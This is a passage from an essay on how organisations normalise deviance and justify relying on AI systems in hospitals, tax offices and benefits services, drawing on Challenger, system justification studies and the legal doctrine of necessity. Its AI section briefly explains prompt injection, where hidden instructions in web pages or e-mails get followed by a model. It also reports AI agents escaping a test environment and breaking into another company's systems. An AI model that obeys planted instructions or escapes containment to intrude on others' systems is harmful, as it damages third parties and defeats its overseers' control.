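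The warnings were less clear at the time than they look now. After a flight with a damaged ring, several might come back clean, which suggested that the repair had worked. The worst damage up to then came on a January 1985 launch that followed three freezing nights, but the engineers had no proof that cold was the cause and thought such weather unlikely to return. By the middle of that year the rings were eroding on every flight. The engineers knew that their new way of positioning the rings would increase erosion, so they saw the damage as a sign that they understood the joint.

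An invented example shows how much error a moving standard can allow. A hospital's software misses 10 fractures in every 1,000 X-rays of broken bones, and the hospital investigates only if the figure gets more than 20% worse than in the previous quarter. The misses could rise by 20% each quarter, to 12, then 14.4, and reach about 43 after two years without triggering an investigation. If the hospital compared each figure with the original 10 instead, it would investigate in the second quarter, when the misses reached 14.4.

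Vaughan found that the managers had followed every launch rule, and that the engineers who argued against launching on the last night had themselves for years recommended flying with damaged rings. The presidential commission on the disaster had blamed the managers, and in the popular account they knowingly gambled with astronauts' lives under pressure to keep to a schedule. In Vaughan's view, that pressure worked indirectly. Engineers could not interrupt the schedule for tests while their numbers showed that the boosters were safe, and NASA did not accept intuition as grounds for a delay. Following the rules also made the engineers more confident, because they believed they had then done everything possible.

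The same thing happened again in 2003, when the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way home after a piece of insulating foam had struck it. Vaughan writes in *System Effects* that foam had been coming loose for years and that each safe return strengthened the belief that it was harmless. In NASA's formal review, which was open to all and meant to be adversarial, specialists challenged the case for each launch. The review did not stop the drift toward accepting the risk, because the reviewers depended on the project teams for their data and analysis. Hospitals that have only the seller's figures for an AI system are in much the same position.

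### Applying the idea to AI

In Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applies Vaughan's term to companies that let language models act on people's behalf. He focuses mostly on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or e-mail and the AI program reads and follows them. Developers know that models are vulnerable to this, so it is safest to treat a model's output as untrusted and check it before anything acts on it. Rehberger argues that companies drop these checks through a series of "temporary" shortcuts. Each one seems to do no harm, and companies come to mistake the absence of a successful attack for security.

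His diagnosis is plausible, but his examples are of agents making mistakes and companies accepting known risks. He doesn't show any one company's standards slipping over time. The predicted disaster has also been slow to arrive. In a post also called *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Simon Willison (2025) recommended the essay and wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection until it caused serious economic harm. A month later, in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) forecast a "Challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents within a year. He admitted that every six months he had predicted a headline-grabbing injection attack, and that he had yet to see one.

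Those failed forecasts are evidence that such attacks are harder, or less attractive to criminals, than Willison had supposed. A serious incident did follow in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But this happened during OpenAI's own evaluation, so it was a containment failure, not the injection attack he had in mind.

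In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to the companies that build the most advanced models. They compare these companies with NASA, the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which partly melted down in 1979, and Boeing, whose 737 MAX crashed twice. In all three cases they find pressure to produce, confidence drawn from past success, and warnings that never reached the people who could act on them. They also find that oversight had lost its independence. For example, Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the US aviation regulator was supposed to supervise.

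Barkett and colleagues concede that their evidence about AI is consistent with normalisation but doesn't prove it. They chose the three cases for their thorough investigation records, which exist because all three ended in disaster. Organisations that drifted and then corrected themselves left no such records, so the cases don't indicate how often drift ends badly. They also acknowledge that a company that loosens its safety rules may be learning from experience. They propose comparing dates to see whether revisions follow new safety findings, which would suggest learning, or a competitor's launch, which would suggest drift. Nobody appears to have made this comparison yet.

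NASA's engineers started from a clear standard, since the design called for no damage to the rings. A hospital or benefits office that buys an AI system without deciding how many errors it will tolerate has no standard to drift from. Its problem is simply that it never checked, but the results may be just as bad.

### Five tax models

A federal memo requires the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), to document assessments of AI that can seriously affect people. In September 2026, the Treasury's inspector for tax matters published a review of five of these models, which the IRS already used to help choose cases for staff to work on. ExecutiveGov (2026) reported that two of the five had no documented impact assessment, while the other three had been assessed under older guidance. Four of the five had no record of data quality testing.

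Program managers and data scientists told the inspector that their teams had checked the data and found it fit for use, and they may well be right despite the missing documents. But without a record, nobody else can repeat a check or see whether its result still holds after the data changes. According to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, officials agreed that better records would help but had not made them a priority. There was also reason to be careful with this data, because the models draw on an internal data warehouse whose web page advises staff not to use it in place of the original systems for operational decisions.

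A check that exists only in someone's memory is especially risky when people are leaving. FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency's 'AI efforts will not succeed,' GAO says* (2026) covers a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The IRS unit that oversees both the warehouse and the agency's list of AI uses had lost 63 people who worked on AI at least part of the time. IRS officials also expected fewer audits and therefore less training data for the models. Fewer audits would leave less evidence of whether the models' selections were sound.

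The list of AI uses has meanwhile grown quickly. GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026) counted 10 uses in August 2022 and 126 in June 2025, and the inspector counted 225 that December. Five models are too few to show how many of the 225 lack records, but the problem extends beyond models that select cases. Bramwell, in *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?*, reports that the same inspector found the agency had no performance measures for its chatbots and live chat and collected unreliable data about them.

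The IRS accepted the inspector's recommendations. It had introduced standard data checks in July, before the report came out, and it promised that by November 2026 it would finish impact assessments of the models already in use. If the results are poor, the agency will have to decide whether to stop using models that its staff have built into their work.

### Checking first

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which supplies forecasts to national weather services, tested AI models before relying on them. Its established model calculates the weather from the laws of physics. In 2023 the centre began running AI models from Huawei, Nvidia and Google DeepMind, which learn from decades of past weather, and published their forecasts as experiments. *The Rise of Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Ben Bouallègue et al., 2024) compared Huawei's model with the physical one, using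 weather-station measurements among other evidence. The AI model was about as accurate on many measures, but its forecasts were too smooth and it was poor at predicting the strength of tropical cyclones.

The centre released a trial version of its own AI model in October 2023 and evaluated it for 16 months before putting it into regular service in February 2025. The centre reported that by then the AI model beat the physical model by up to 20% on some measures. It kept the physical model running, so forecasters still have a fallback that they use every day. They would need the physical model anyway, because the AI model starts each forecast from a description of the atmosphere that the centre prepares partly with the physical model.

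Weather forecasters can score every forecast within days, at little extra cost, because the weather arrives whatever they predicted. A tax office has to pay staff to find out whether its model was right to pass over a return. It could choose 300 of the passed-over returns at random and have experienced staff examine them in full. If they found no problems, and were good enough to have caught any that were there, the office could say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of all the returns the model passed over had problems.

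## How dependence softens moral judgement

A tax office will check the returns its model passed over only if somebody there wants to know whether the model missed anything. The cost of checking is one reason not to want to know. Psychologists have proposed another, that people who depend on a system become reluctant to think badly of it.

John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji introduced system justification theory in 1994. They argued that people are motivated to see the social arrangements they live under as fair and legitimate, even when those arrangements put them at a disadvantage. Later researchers added that this motive grows stronger when people rely on a system or cannot escape it. Believing that a system one needs is failing is uncomfortable, and people who have no alternative to switch to may find it easier to decide that the system is sound. They then have a reason to avoid any news to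 the contrary.

A patient of the imagined hospital might go through the whole chain. She doesn't know how software reads an X-ray, so she feels she must leave the matter to the hospital. No other hospital is near, so she comes to trust this one, and when the local newspaper reports missed fractures, she skips the article. But it is just as easy to imagine her reading it closely, because a patient with nowhere else to go has more reason than anyone to worry about missed fractures.

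### Fusion, oil and the recession

Shepherd and Kay (2012), in *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance*, tested the chain in five studies, with the government as the system people depend on. In most of the studies, they varied how complicated an issue seemed, expecting that people who felt unable to understand it would feel more dependent on the government. They did not change how much anyone actually depended on it.

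In the first study, 48 students read about two experimental energy technologies, either in plain words or in technical jargon, and then rated how far they trusted Canada's energy agencies to manage them. In the second, 46 students read about a biofuel, and Shepherd and Kay also measured dependence by asking how well pictures of one figure relying on another represented the public and the government. In the fifth, 58 Canadian adults read either a plain or a complicated account of the economy. The averages below are on nine-point scales, except the last row, which is on a seven-point scale.

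| What people rated | After the plain text | After the complicated text |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: trust in the energy agencies | 5.39 | 6.31 |
| Study 2: the public's dependence on government | 4.28 | 5.13 |
| Study 2: trust in the energy agencies | 4.53 | 5.37 |
| Study 5: the public's dependence on government | 3.64 | 4.83 |
| Study 5: trust in government on the economy | 3.66 | 4.94 |
| Study 5: wish to avoid hearing about the economy | 2.40 | 3.12 |

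Every difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but the samples are small. In the first study, the gap in trust is 0.92 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.03 to 1.8, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the measured size. Even if the true effect matched the measured one, a study with 24 people in each group would detect it only a little over half the time, and the first two studies would both detect their effects only about a quarter of the time. This doesn't show that anything went wrong, but it is a reason to repeat the studies with larger samples.

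The students' trust may also have been reasonable, since someone who cannot follow the physics may be wise to rely on people who can, and Shepherd and Kay had told the students that the agencies included scientists. The second study partly tests this explanation. Students who read the jargon were also more willing to let politicians, instead of scientists, have the final say on energy, which respect for expertise would not predict. Their support was 4.17, compared with 3.37 in the other group, but both groups still leaned against the idea, as the middle of the scale was 5.

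Two other studies looked at whether people avoid bad news. Shepherd and Kay told each of 163 Americans that their country had either 40 or 240 years of oil left. People who found energy policy complicated were more likely than others to say they would rather not know how bad the situation was, but only if they had read that the oil would last 40 years. Shepherd and Kay see this as a defence against a threat, because boredom with a difficult subject should not get worse as the subject becomes urgent.

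In early 2011, 197 Americans were asked which of nine articles about the economy they would like to read, and they believed they might have to read one. Among those the recession had hit hardest, a complicated account of the economy reduced interest in articles with gloomy or vague titles, but not in those with cheerful ones. Among those it had hardly affected, the same account increased interest in the gloomy articles. So complexity does not put everyone off, and the results support the theory among the people with most at stake, who are the ones a service would most need to hear from.

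Only the fifth study tested the whole chain at once. Adults who read the complicated account ticked fewer things they could do to get through the recession (5.07 out of 18, against 7.23), felt more dependent on the government, trusted it more and were less keen to hear about the economy. Shepherd and Kay found that this order fitted the answers better than two others they tried. But only the text was randomly assigned, so the experiment can show that the text changed people's trust, but not that the feeling of dependence did, since people who feel dependent may differ from others in many ways. Shepherd and Kay also acknowledge that they have no data over time, so they can only infer the final step, in which avoiding news keeps people ignorant and therefore dependent. People who read the complicated text still mostly wanted to know about the economy, with an average avoidance score of 3.12,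 below the scale's midpoint of 4.

### Telling people they depend on something

In 2009, Kay and other colleagues changed people's feeling of dependence directly. *The System Justification Conundrum* (Owuamalam, Rubin and Spears, 2016) reprints the passages Kay's team used. In one, students read that the country they live in has enormous effects on their lives, through taxes, jobs, health care and education, and even on how happy they will be with a future partner. In another, they read the same argument about their university.

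The students then judged a funding policy. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Why Do People Defend Unjust, Inept, and Corrupt Systems?*, those led to feel dependent on their university defended the policy if it came from the university and disapproved of it if it came from the government. Students who felt dependent on the government did the reverse. This reversal is better evidence than a simple rise in approval, because it shows the passages hadn't just put everyone in an agreeable mood.

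Being unable to leave seems to have a similar effect. In another experiment described by the Association for Psychological Science, participants learned that men in their country earned 20% more than women. Those who felt that they could not emigrate tended to attribute the gap to innate differences between the sexes rather than to an unfair system. According to Shepherd and Kay, people reminded of how hard it was to leave also became more critical of those who found fault with the system. If this happens inside organisations, an employee who reports errors in a system that nobody can replace may face hostility from colleagues who would have welcomed the same report a few years earlier.

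Jojanneke van der Toorn's *The legitimation of inequality* summarises five studies she published with Tom Tyler and John Jost in 2011 on *outcome dependence*, which means that somebody else controls whether a person gets what they need. In three studies outside the laboratory, in education, politics and law, people who depended more on an authority also trusted it more and were more willing to defer to it. Fair procedures and favourable results did not explain the difference. Two experiments showed that increasing people's dependence made them see the authority as more legitimate and comply with further requests.

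In those experiments, people who depended heavily on the authority also rated their own results higher than other participants rated theirs, although the results were identical. Similarly, a hospital patient with nowhere else to go would rate a four-hour wait more favourably than a patient who had alternatives. Hospitals with the least competition would then score best in satisfaction surveys. This is a concern for any service that measures an AI system's success by user satisfaction, which may reflect the lack of an alternative.

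In the field studies, trust may have come before dependence. *A sense of powerlessness fosters system justification* (van der Toorn, Feinberg and colleagues, 2015) reports that American employees who depended more on their jobs financially also saw their supervisors as more legitimate. But people who respect their supervisor may stay longer, take on a mortgage and so come to depend on the job. The experiments avoid that problem, although they involve a much weaker and briefer dependence than that of an employee with a mortgage.

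### A flood in five countries

The largest of these experiments found the opposite of what the theory predicts. Mazepus and van Leeuwen (2019), in *Fairness matters when responding to disasters*, asked 2,677 people, nearly all students, in the Netherlands, France, Poland, Ukraine and Russia to imagine that a flood had hit their region. In half of the stories, the family's house was damaged and food was short, so the family depended on government help. In the other half, the family had lost only a car used at weekends. The stories also varied whether officials listened to the victims, whether aid went to everyone in need, and whether the participant's own family got any. Participants rated the government's legitimacy from 1 to 7.

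| Feature of the story | Legitimacy without it | Legitimacy with it |
|---|---|---|
| The family depends on help | 3.97 | 3.74 |
| The family receives help | 3.63 | 4.08 |
| Officials listen to the victims | 3.55 | 4.17 |
| Aid goes to everyone in need | 3.41 | 4.31 |

Dependence lowered legitimacy in three of the countries and made no difference in France and Poland. The drop was much smaller than the rise from fairness, and it appeared only in stories where the family got no help. If help arrived, dependent families judged the government much as the others did.

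Mazepus and van Leeuwen acknowledge two weaknesses in their test. Participants imagined a flood, which is not the same as living with dependence every day, and some may have expected an insurer, not the government, to pay for the car. They suggest that the link between dependence and legitimacy either does not exist or is limited to North America, where most of the supporting studies took place.

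The results may also differ because the government's failings differed. Kay's students judged a funding policy that did them no visible harm, whereas the flood victims who turned against the government had asked for help with a damaged house and received nothing. Dependence may make people tolerant of a system's faults in general but less so of faults that harm them. These studies did not test this explanation, but it would matter for hospitals and benefit offices, where an AI system's errors affect a small share of the people who use the service.

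### Loyalty or self-interest

Owuamalam and colleagues doubt that people have a separate motive to defend the system. The passages Kay used to create a feeling of dependence listed jobs, taxes and health care, so they also reminded students of their own interests. A student who believes her career depends on her university has an ordinary reason to want it well funded. Kay and his colleagues had tried to rule this out by showing that the passages did not change the students' self-esteem, which they treated as a measure of personal interest. But one of the two questions they used to measure *dependence* was whether the government's actions "affect me personally", which also sounds like personal interest.

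The critics also find a contradiction in the theory. Jost and his colleagues drew on cognitive dissonance theory, which holds that people feel discomfort when their beliefs clash and adjust one of them to relieve it. They predicted that disadvantaged people would defend the system most when they were not thinking about their own interests. But dissonance is supposed to be greatest when the clashing beliefs matter to the person, so someone who barely cares about his group's position would have little discomfort to relieve.

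*System Justification Among the Disadvantaged* sets out the critics' rival account, in which people at the bottom may support a system for reasons that don't require a special need to believe it is fair. They may support it because they cannot honestly deny that the group above them does better, because they hope to rise one day, or because they identify with the whole country and not just their own group.

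Survey evidence has also been a problem for the theory. Mazepus and van Leeuwen cite a large analysis by Mark Brandt in which income, education and social class either had little relation to trust in authorities or were related to it in ways the theory did not predict. The theory's defenders reply that these factors measure status, whereas power is what matters. *Subjective status and perceived legitimacy across countries* explains their view that people who lack control over things they need can regain some sense of control by trusting whoever has it. This reply is reasonable, and it fits dependence better than the original theory did, since a well-paid engineer can depend completely on a power grid. But it also means that surveys of income and class can no longer be used to support the theory.

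Defenders of system justification theory also rely on a wide range of evidence. *System Justification*, by Jost, Liviatan and colleagues, reviews fifteen years of research supporting the view that people are motivated to defend social systems. ISSEP's *Précis for A Theory of System Justification* adds that public concern about inequality has generally declined while inequality has grown, and that slavery, caste and apartheid lasted a long time while appearing legitimate. The historical cases are weak evidence about motives, because those systems also had police and armies. Some of the older experiments may not replicate. FORRT's *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification* records one attempt to repeat a 2005 study by Kay and colleagues. That attempt, a preregistered Japanese study from 2026, found no effect. The 2005 study was about threats to a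 system, so the failure to replicate it does not directly undermine the work on dependence.

For an essential service, the two accounts differ most over the people the system injures. If self-interest explains the support, the staff and patients who benefit will defend the system and the injured will complain. If people need to believe in whatever they depend on, some of the injured will defend it too, and complaints will understate the harm. The flood experiment supports the self-interest account. So if injured people can complain easily, many of them probably will, though the service should not treat the number of complaints as the number of injuries.

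### Cars and meat

People also judge a harm more gently when it comes from something they regard as a normal part of life. Ian Walker, Alan Tapp and Adrian Davis named one form of this *motonormativity* in a 2023 paper of that title. They gave each of 2,157 British adults one of two sets of statements that differed only in a few words. In one group, 75% agreed that people shouldn't smoke in crowded places where others have to breathe the fumes, but only 17% of the other group agreed when the statement was about driving and car fumes.

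Walker and his colleagues attribute the gap to an unconscious bias in favour of cars. But part of the gap may have a more reasonable explanation, because many people need to drive through towns and nobody needs to smoke in them. People may accept that need as an excuse even if it isn't a good one. If dependence softens judgement, people who cannot get to work without a car should have been the most forgiving. Comparing 75% with 17% cannot show whether they were, because it doesn't separate people by how much they depended on a car.

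To study how people defend a habit when someone challenges it, Jared Piazza and colleagues asked people why it is acceptable to eat meat. Their 2015 paper, *Rationalizing meat consumption*, sorted the answers into four defences: eating meat is natural, normal, necessary or nice. Between 83% and 91% of the reasons fitted one of these. People who agreed more strongly with the four defences also ate more meat and extended moral concern to fewer animals. This correlation could arise because people who like meat look for reasons to eat it, or because people who believe the reasons see no need to stop.

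The meat study suggests that people who would rather not change are quick to call what they do necessary. In many countries, people who say they need meat live among healthy vegetarians, whose example is evidence against the claim. An organisation that says it cannot do without an AI system can rarely compare itself with a similar organisation that manages without one, particularly once its peers have bought the same system.

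### Less anger at a machine

AI may also soften moral judgement in a way unrelated to dependence. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) compared people's reactions to discrimination by humans and by algorithms. Gaskell's *We’re More Comfortable With Discrimination When It Is Done By Algorithms* reports that the research included eight experiments with more than 3,900 participants in Canada, Norway and the United States. Participants read about cases such as hiring decisions that disadvantaged women, and they were less outraged if an algorithm had made the decisions.

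An earlier manuscript of the paper, *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Outrage than Human Discrimination*, calls this an "algorithmic outrage deficit" and attributes it to motive. A manager who rejects women may despise them, but people assume a program cannot despise anyone. People can become angrier when they see a human motive behind the program. Participants were more outraged when they read that male programmers at a company known for sexism had written the hiring algorithm. Among about 150 technology workers in Norway, those who said they knew more about AI were less outraged by algorithmic discrimination.

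Later work partly supports the finding. Xu, Yu and Peng (2022), in *Algorithmic discrimination causes less desire for moral punishment than human discrimination*, found that people also have less desire to punish an algorithm than a person. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), when an AI system gave a discriminatory reason for its decision, participants blamed its developer and user more, but not the system itself. So people may keep their standards but apply them to someone else. That would be a healthier result than the first experiments suggest, provided the public can find out who built the system and who chose to use it.

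*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) challenges the proposed explanation, which one of its co-authors had helped to develop. Across four studies with 1,252 participants, people saw an algorithm as more motivated by sexism than a person who had done the same thing. This was a conference poster, so it deserves less weight than a full paper. If the finding is right, people may still be less outraged by algorithms, but not because they think algorithms have no prejudice.

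Some people object to machines making certain judgements at all. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) argues that it feels dehumanising when a computer makes a judgement that seems to require a human, and that a machine cannot feel guilty about its mistakes. Someone with this view could still react mildly to a particular biased decision, which may be why public debate about algorithms can be heated while participants in experiments stay fairly calm.

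These experiments also leave out the hardest part of judging a real system, which is noticing that it is biased. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) told participants which group the algorithm favoured, rather than rely on them to work it out. Someone who is refused benefits is not told this. Most people who suffer from a biased system will not be outraged, because they see one decision and have nothing to compare it with.

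### Acceptance and resignation

The experiments on dependence studied governments, universities and employers, not AI, and in the studies of biased algorithms nobody relied on the algorithm. The claim that a hospital or benefits office will judge an AI system more kindly because it depends on the system is therefore an inference. It is plausible for staff, whose work would become harder without the system, but less clear for patients and claimants, who depend on the service and may care little about which software it uses.

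An experiment could test fairly cheaply whether dependence softens moral judgement. Researchers would give two groups of staff the same AI tool for several months, keeping the old method in working order for one group and removing it for the other. They would then offer both groups the same report on the tool's errors. If dependence softens judgement, fewer people in the group without the old method would choose to read the report, and those who did would ask for fewer changes.

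The researchers would also have to distinguish acceptance from resignation, since people stop objecting in both cases. Kay insists that justifying a system is different from putting up with it. In the Association for Psychological Science's account, he says that people who justify the status quo "also come to see it as what should be". A resigned person still thinks the system is bad but expects objecting to change nothing.

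Some of the measures in this research don't separate seeing an authority as legitimate from merely going along with it. In the flood experiment, one of the seven questions about legitimacy asked whether people would be ready to protest against the decision. Someone who thought the government corrupt and protest useless would answer no, and that answer would count as a sign of legitimacy. Van der Toorn's participants complied with an authority's further requests, which could likewise reflect either respect or caution.

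Asking people what they would choose if they had an alternative is a better test of support than asking whether they are content. Suppose that 100 benefit claimants say they are content for software to sort their letters, but 70 of them would switch to human readers who were just as fast. A minister who quoted only the first answer would report unanimous support, although at most 30 claimants prefer the software or don't mind which they get. The other 70 have put up with it and could become critics as soon as an alternative appeared.

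People can only accept or resign themselves to a system they know about. The UK's benefits department did not tell claimants that software was scanning their letters, so their lack of complaints is not evidence that they accepted it or were resigned to it.

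## When "we cannot do without it" is a good argument

The citizens of ancient Athens knew that their way of life relied on slavery. Most households had at least one slave, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Three Philosophers on Slavery*, yet no movement arose to abolish slavery. In *Shame and Necessity*, the philosopher Bernard Williams (1993) argued that most Greeks considered slavery necessary rather than just. Calling it unjust would have implied that it ought to end, and hardly anyone could picture the life they valued continuing without slaves, so they seldom asked whether it was just.

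On this account, the Greeks had all the moral ideas they needed. *A moral test*, a Philobiblon blog post on Williams's *Shame and Necessity*, repeats an ancient line he quotes, that nobody is a slave by nature and chance enslaves the body. Gisela Striker, who reviewed the book in the London Review of Books, explains that the Greeks saw enslavement as a calamity for the victim, and that a few openly called it unjust. Williams thought that modern people are in much the same position with some of their own institutions. They can see that these institutions treat some people brutally and arbitrarily, but they have watched the alternatives collapse and have not settled how far a good life for some requires suffering by others.

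Aristotle went further and defended slavery. He argued that some people are slaves by nature because they cannot deliberate for themselves, and that the rule of some over others is "not only necessary, but expedient". In Williams's summary, quoted in Philobiblon's *Women and the ancient Greeks*, society needs people to fill certain roles, and "nature provides the casting". Williams thought that "if there is something worse than accepting slavery, it consists in defending it" (quoted in Lockwood, 2007, *Is Natural Slavery Beneficial?*).

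The slaves Aristotle saw had no real education and spent their lives at forced labour, so many of them probably did reason less well than free citizens. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Aristotle's Defense of Slavery* (2019) points out that he mistook this result of slavery for the slaves' nature. Using hospital software is nowhere near as wrong as slavery, but a hospital can make the same error of reasoning if it stops training radiologists and then cites their lack of practice as proof that it needs the software. Aristotle did see that the need for slaves depended on the tools of the day. He wrote in the *Politics* that if shuttles could weave by themselves, masters would have no use for slaves.

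Other scholars dispute that the Greeks mostly left the question alone. Garnsey, in *Ideas of Slavery from Aristotle to Augustine*, uses ten centuries of sources to argue that the ancients did not accept slavery passively, and that Aristotle was not the only one to think about it systematically. Public Seminar's *What did Aristotle think about slavery* notes that other teachers in Athens considered slavery a mere convention. An essay in The New York Review of Books describes a popular view in fourth-century Athens that slaves were barbarians, and that the natural enmity between Greeks and barbarians gave Greeks a right to own them. If that view was widespread, many Greeks did defend slavery as right. American slaveholders later combined the two defences, claiming that a leisured aristocracy needed slaves and that slavery was good for the enslaved.

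Striker suggests that people who say they cannot imagine an alternative may be in bad faith, because they may prefer not to look for one. She adds that the same criticism applies to modern societies. Williams's history may therefore be too simple, but he did recognize that a claim of necessity can end a discussion about justice without settling the question. Sometimes the claim is a good reason to end the discussion, and we can find out by examining each step of the argument.

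### The argument in four lines

For an AI system in an essential service, it runs as follows:

1. The service is essential.
2. Nobody can provide it without this AI system.
3. Nobody deserves blame for what they cannot avoid.
4. So nobody deserves blame for using the system.

International lawyers have long dealt with a similar excuse. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted a set of articles on state responsibility. Article 25 sets out when a state may plead necessity for breaking an obligation. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and it must not seriously damage an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed. A state that contributed to the emergency cannot use the plea. The article applies to states, not hospitals, but it is a useful model because courts and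 tribunals have ruled on the plea in real disputes.

One of those disputes shows that a plea of necessity can fail even when the interest it cites is essential. The Ottoman Empire delayed paying a debt to Russia and blamed its desperate finances. The arbitrators accepted that a state need not ruin itself to pay a debt, but they found it a gross exaggeration to say that paying 6 million francs would have endangered the empire's existence. Similarly, hospital care is essential, but reporting every routine X-ray by the same afternoon is not. A hospital that pleads necessity has to name the part of its care that would fail without the software and say how soon patients would suffer.

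When people claim that a service cannot be provided without an AI system, they often mean only that the alternatives cost more. Under Article 25, a plea of necessity fails if the state had another lawful option, even a more expensive or less convenient one. Most claims that a service needs AI would fail that test, because the service could hire people. The test is probably too strict for a hospital with a fixed budget, where hiring radiologists means spending less on other patients' treatment. A fairer rule would let the hospital count cost, provided that it lists the alternatives, prices them, and says what it would have to give up to pay for them. Someone else should then check the list, because the hospital has an interest in the answer, as a state does when it pleads necessity. The International Court of Justice has held that a state is not the sole judge of its own necessity.

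### This year and in ten years

A claim of necessity also needs a date, because it can be true now and false in a few years. The imagined hospital reads 600 X-rays a day with its software and could read only 280 without it, so its managers are right that it cannot cope without the software today. Suppose they now send the seven remaining radiologists on a refresher course that brings them back to 50 readings a day each, or 350 in all, and every year hire one more radiologist than they lose. After five years, the hospital will have twelve radiologists, who can read all 600 X-rays without the software.

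Suppose the managers hire nobody, skip the course, and lose one radiologist every two years. After ten years, the two who are left can read 80 X-rays a day. The claim is more accurate than at the start, but only because the managers spent ten years acting on it.

The hospital's current shortage is therefore a good reason to use the software this year, but it does not justify signing a ten-year contract that the hospital cannot end early, or citing the software as a reason to reject a plan to hire radiologists.

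### Necessity of one's own making

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary suspended its part of the work in 1989 and later abandoned it, pleading an ecological state of necessity. The International Court of Justice rejected the plea in 1997. It was not convinced that stopping the project was the only way to deal with the dangers, and it found that Hungary had helped, "by act or omission", to bring about the situation it complained of.

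Without the rule about contribution, a state could free itself from any obligation by first making the obligation impossible to keep. A hospital could do the same with its duty to check an AI system's work. The imagined hospital caused its own shortage by closing the five posts and letting the remaining radiologists get out of practice. A remote hospital that has advertised for radiologists for years without an applicant may have the same shortage, but did not cause it. Weizenbaum's remark that society had made the computer essential by reshaping itself around it applies to the imagined hospital but not to the remote one.

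The rule is harder to apply to a public service than to the Danube, for two reasons. First, the managers who closed the posts may have had no reason to foresee the result, particularly if the supplier had promised that returning to the old method would be cheap. The test in Article 25 is only whether the state's contribution was substantial, but most people would blame a manager less for an honest mistake than for a gamble. Second, the person who pleads necessity may not be the person who caused it. Rudolf Rojas of the US Department of Agriculture, who said that cutbacks had made human review untenable, had not chosen those cutbacks. Necessity may excuse him but not the government that made them.

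The hospital can keep using the software even if its plea is rejected. A patient who needs an X-ray read tomorrow gains nothing if the hospital stops reading X-rays because it was wrong to close the posts. In international law, a state whose plea fails has broken its obligation and owes reparation, even if it did the only thing that made sense at the time. Likewise, the hospital may be right to keep the software running and still bear some responsibility for the errors.

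### What a good excuse leaves behind

Even if the necessity is real and the service did nothing to cause it, the argument still relies on the idea that nobody deserves blame for what they cannot avoid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), Williams saw a related idea, that people are only obliged to do what they can do, as part of a modern "morality system" that he spent much of his career attacking. In *Shame and Necessity* he used the example of Oedipus, who kills a stranger and marries a widow without knowing that they are his father and mother.

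Lebron (2026), in *Race, Shame, and Tragic Necessity*, reads the play as showing that Oedipus may not deserve blame for acts he did not intend, but is still answerable for them because he did them. Nobody in the play demands his punishment, and he holds himself to account. Striker finds his self-punishment excessive. She compares him with a driver who kills a child that has run in front of her car. The driver may be devastated, but in Striker's view her distress need not be a sense of guilt or responsibility.

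A hospital can decide what to pay an injured patient without settling the disagreement about what Oedipus and the driver should feel. As Striker reports, Williams pointed out that modern law often makes people pay for harm they neither intended nor could have foreseen. A good reason for this, unrelated to blame, is that compensation spreads the loss among the people who benefited. If software lets a hospital treat thousands of people but injures a few, those few would otherwise bear the whole loss from a system that helped everyone else.

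Philosophers have argued longest about cases in which someone deliberately does wrong because every alternative looks worse. Michael Walzer called this the problem of dirty hands in his 1973 article *Political Action*. One of his examples is a leader who orders the torture of a suspected terrorist in the hope of saving hundreds of people. Walzer held that such a leader may be right to give the order and still be guilty of a serious wrong. He later limited the idea to emergencies that threaten a whole community.

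According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, Kai Nielsen thought that a person who chooses the lesser of two evils has acted rightly, and that feeling guilty is different from being guilty. Stephen de Wijze, quoted in Tillyris's *Dirty Hands and Suffering*, replies that the guilt reflects a real conflict within morality, which no choice can fully resolve. A German case discussed by Eggert (2025) shows how a court can recognise both sides. In 2002 Wolfgang Daschner, the deputy police chief of Frankfurt, ordered officers to threaten a kidnapper with torture to make him reveal where a missing boy was. The court convicted Daschner but gave him only a suspended fine.

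A hospital that uses imperfect software does not set out to harm anyone, so its hands are not dirty in Walzer's sense. But if it knows that the software will miss some fractures, it has accepted the resulting harm in advance for the sake of its other patients, and can hardly treat each case as bad luck. Even on Nielsen's view, a hospital that was right to accept the risk would have reason to call back the patients whose X-rays the software misread and compensate them for any harm.

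International law also treats necessity as temporary. Under Article 27 of the same articles, a state that successfully pleads necessity must comply again as soon as the emergency ends, and it may still owe compensation. A dispute between France and New Zealand raised a similar issue. After French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in 1985, the two governments agreed that two of the agents would spend three years on the Pacific island of Hao. France took one of them home early for medical treatment. The arbitrators accepted that there was a medical emergency, but they ruled that France broke the agreement by not sending him back once the reason for his removal had gone.

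The emergency in a short-staffed service may never end by itself, so somebody has to work to end it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this problem extrication, and gives the example of a politician who inherits an unjust war and cannot stop it overnight without making things worse. She may have to continue it for a time, but she must also use that time to change the circumstances that made it seem necessary. If she does not try, her appeal to necessity "should ring hollow". For a hospital, the effort would include hiring, training and trying out other systems. The hospital should budget for this work, because managers can promise to look for alternatives every year without doing so.

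### Better than nothing

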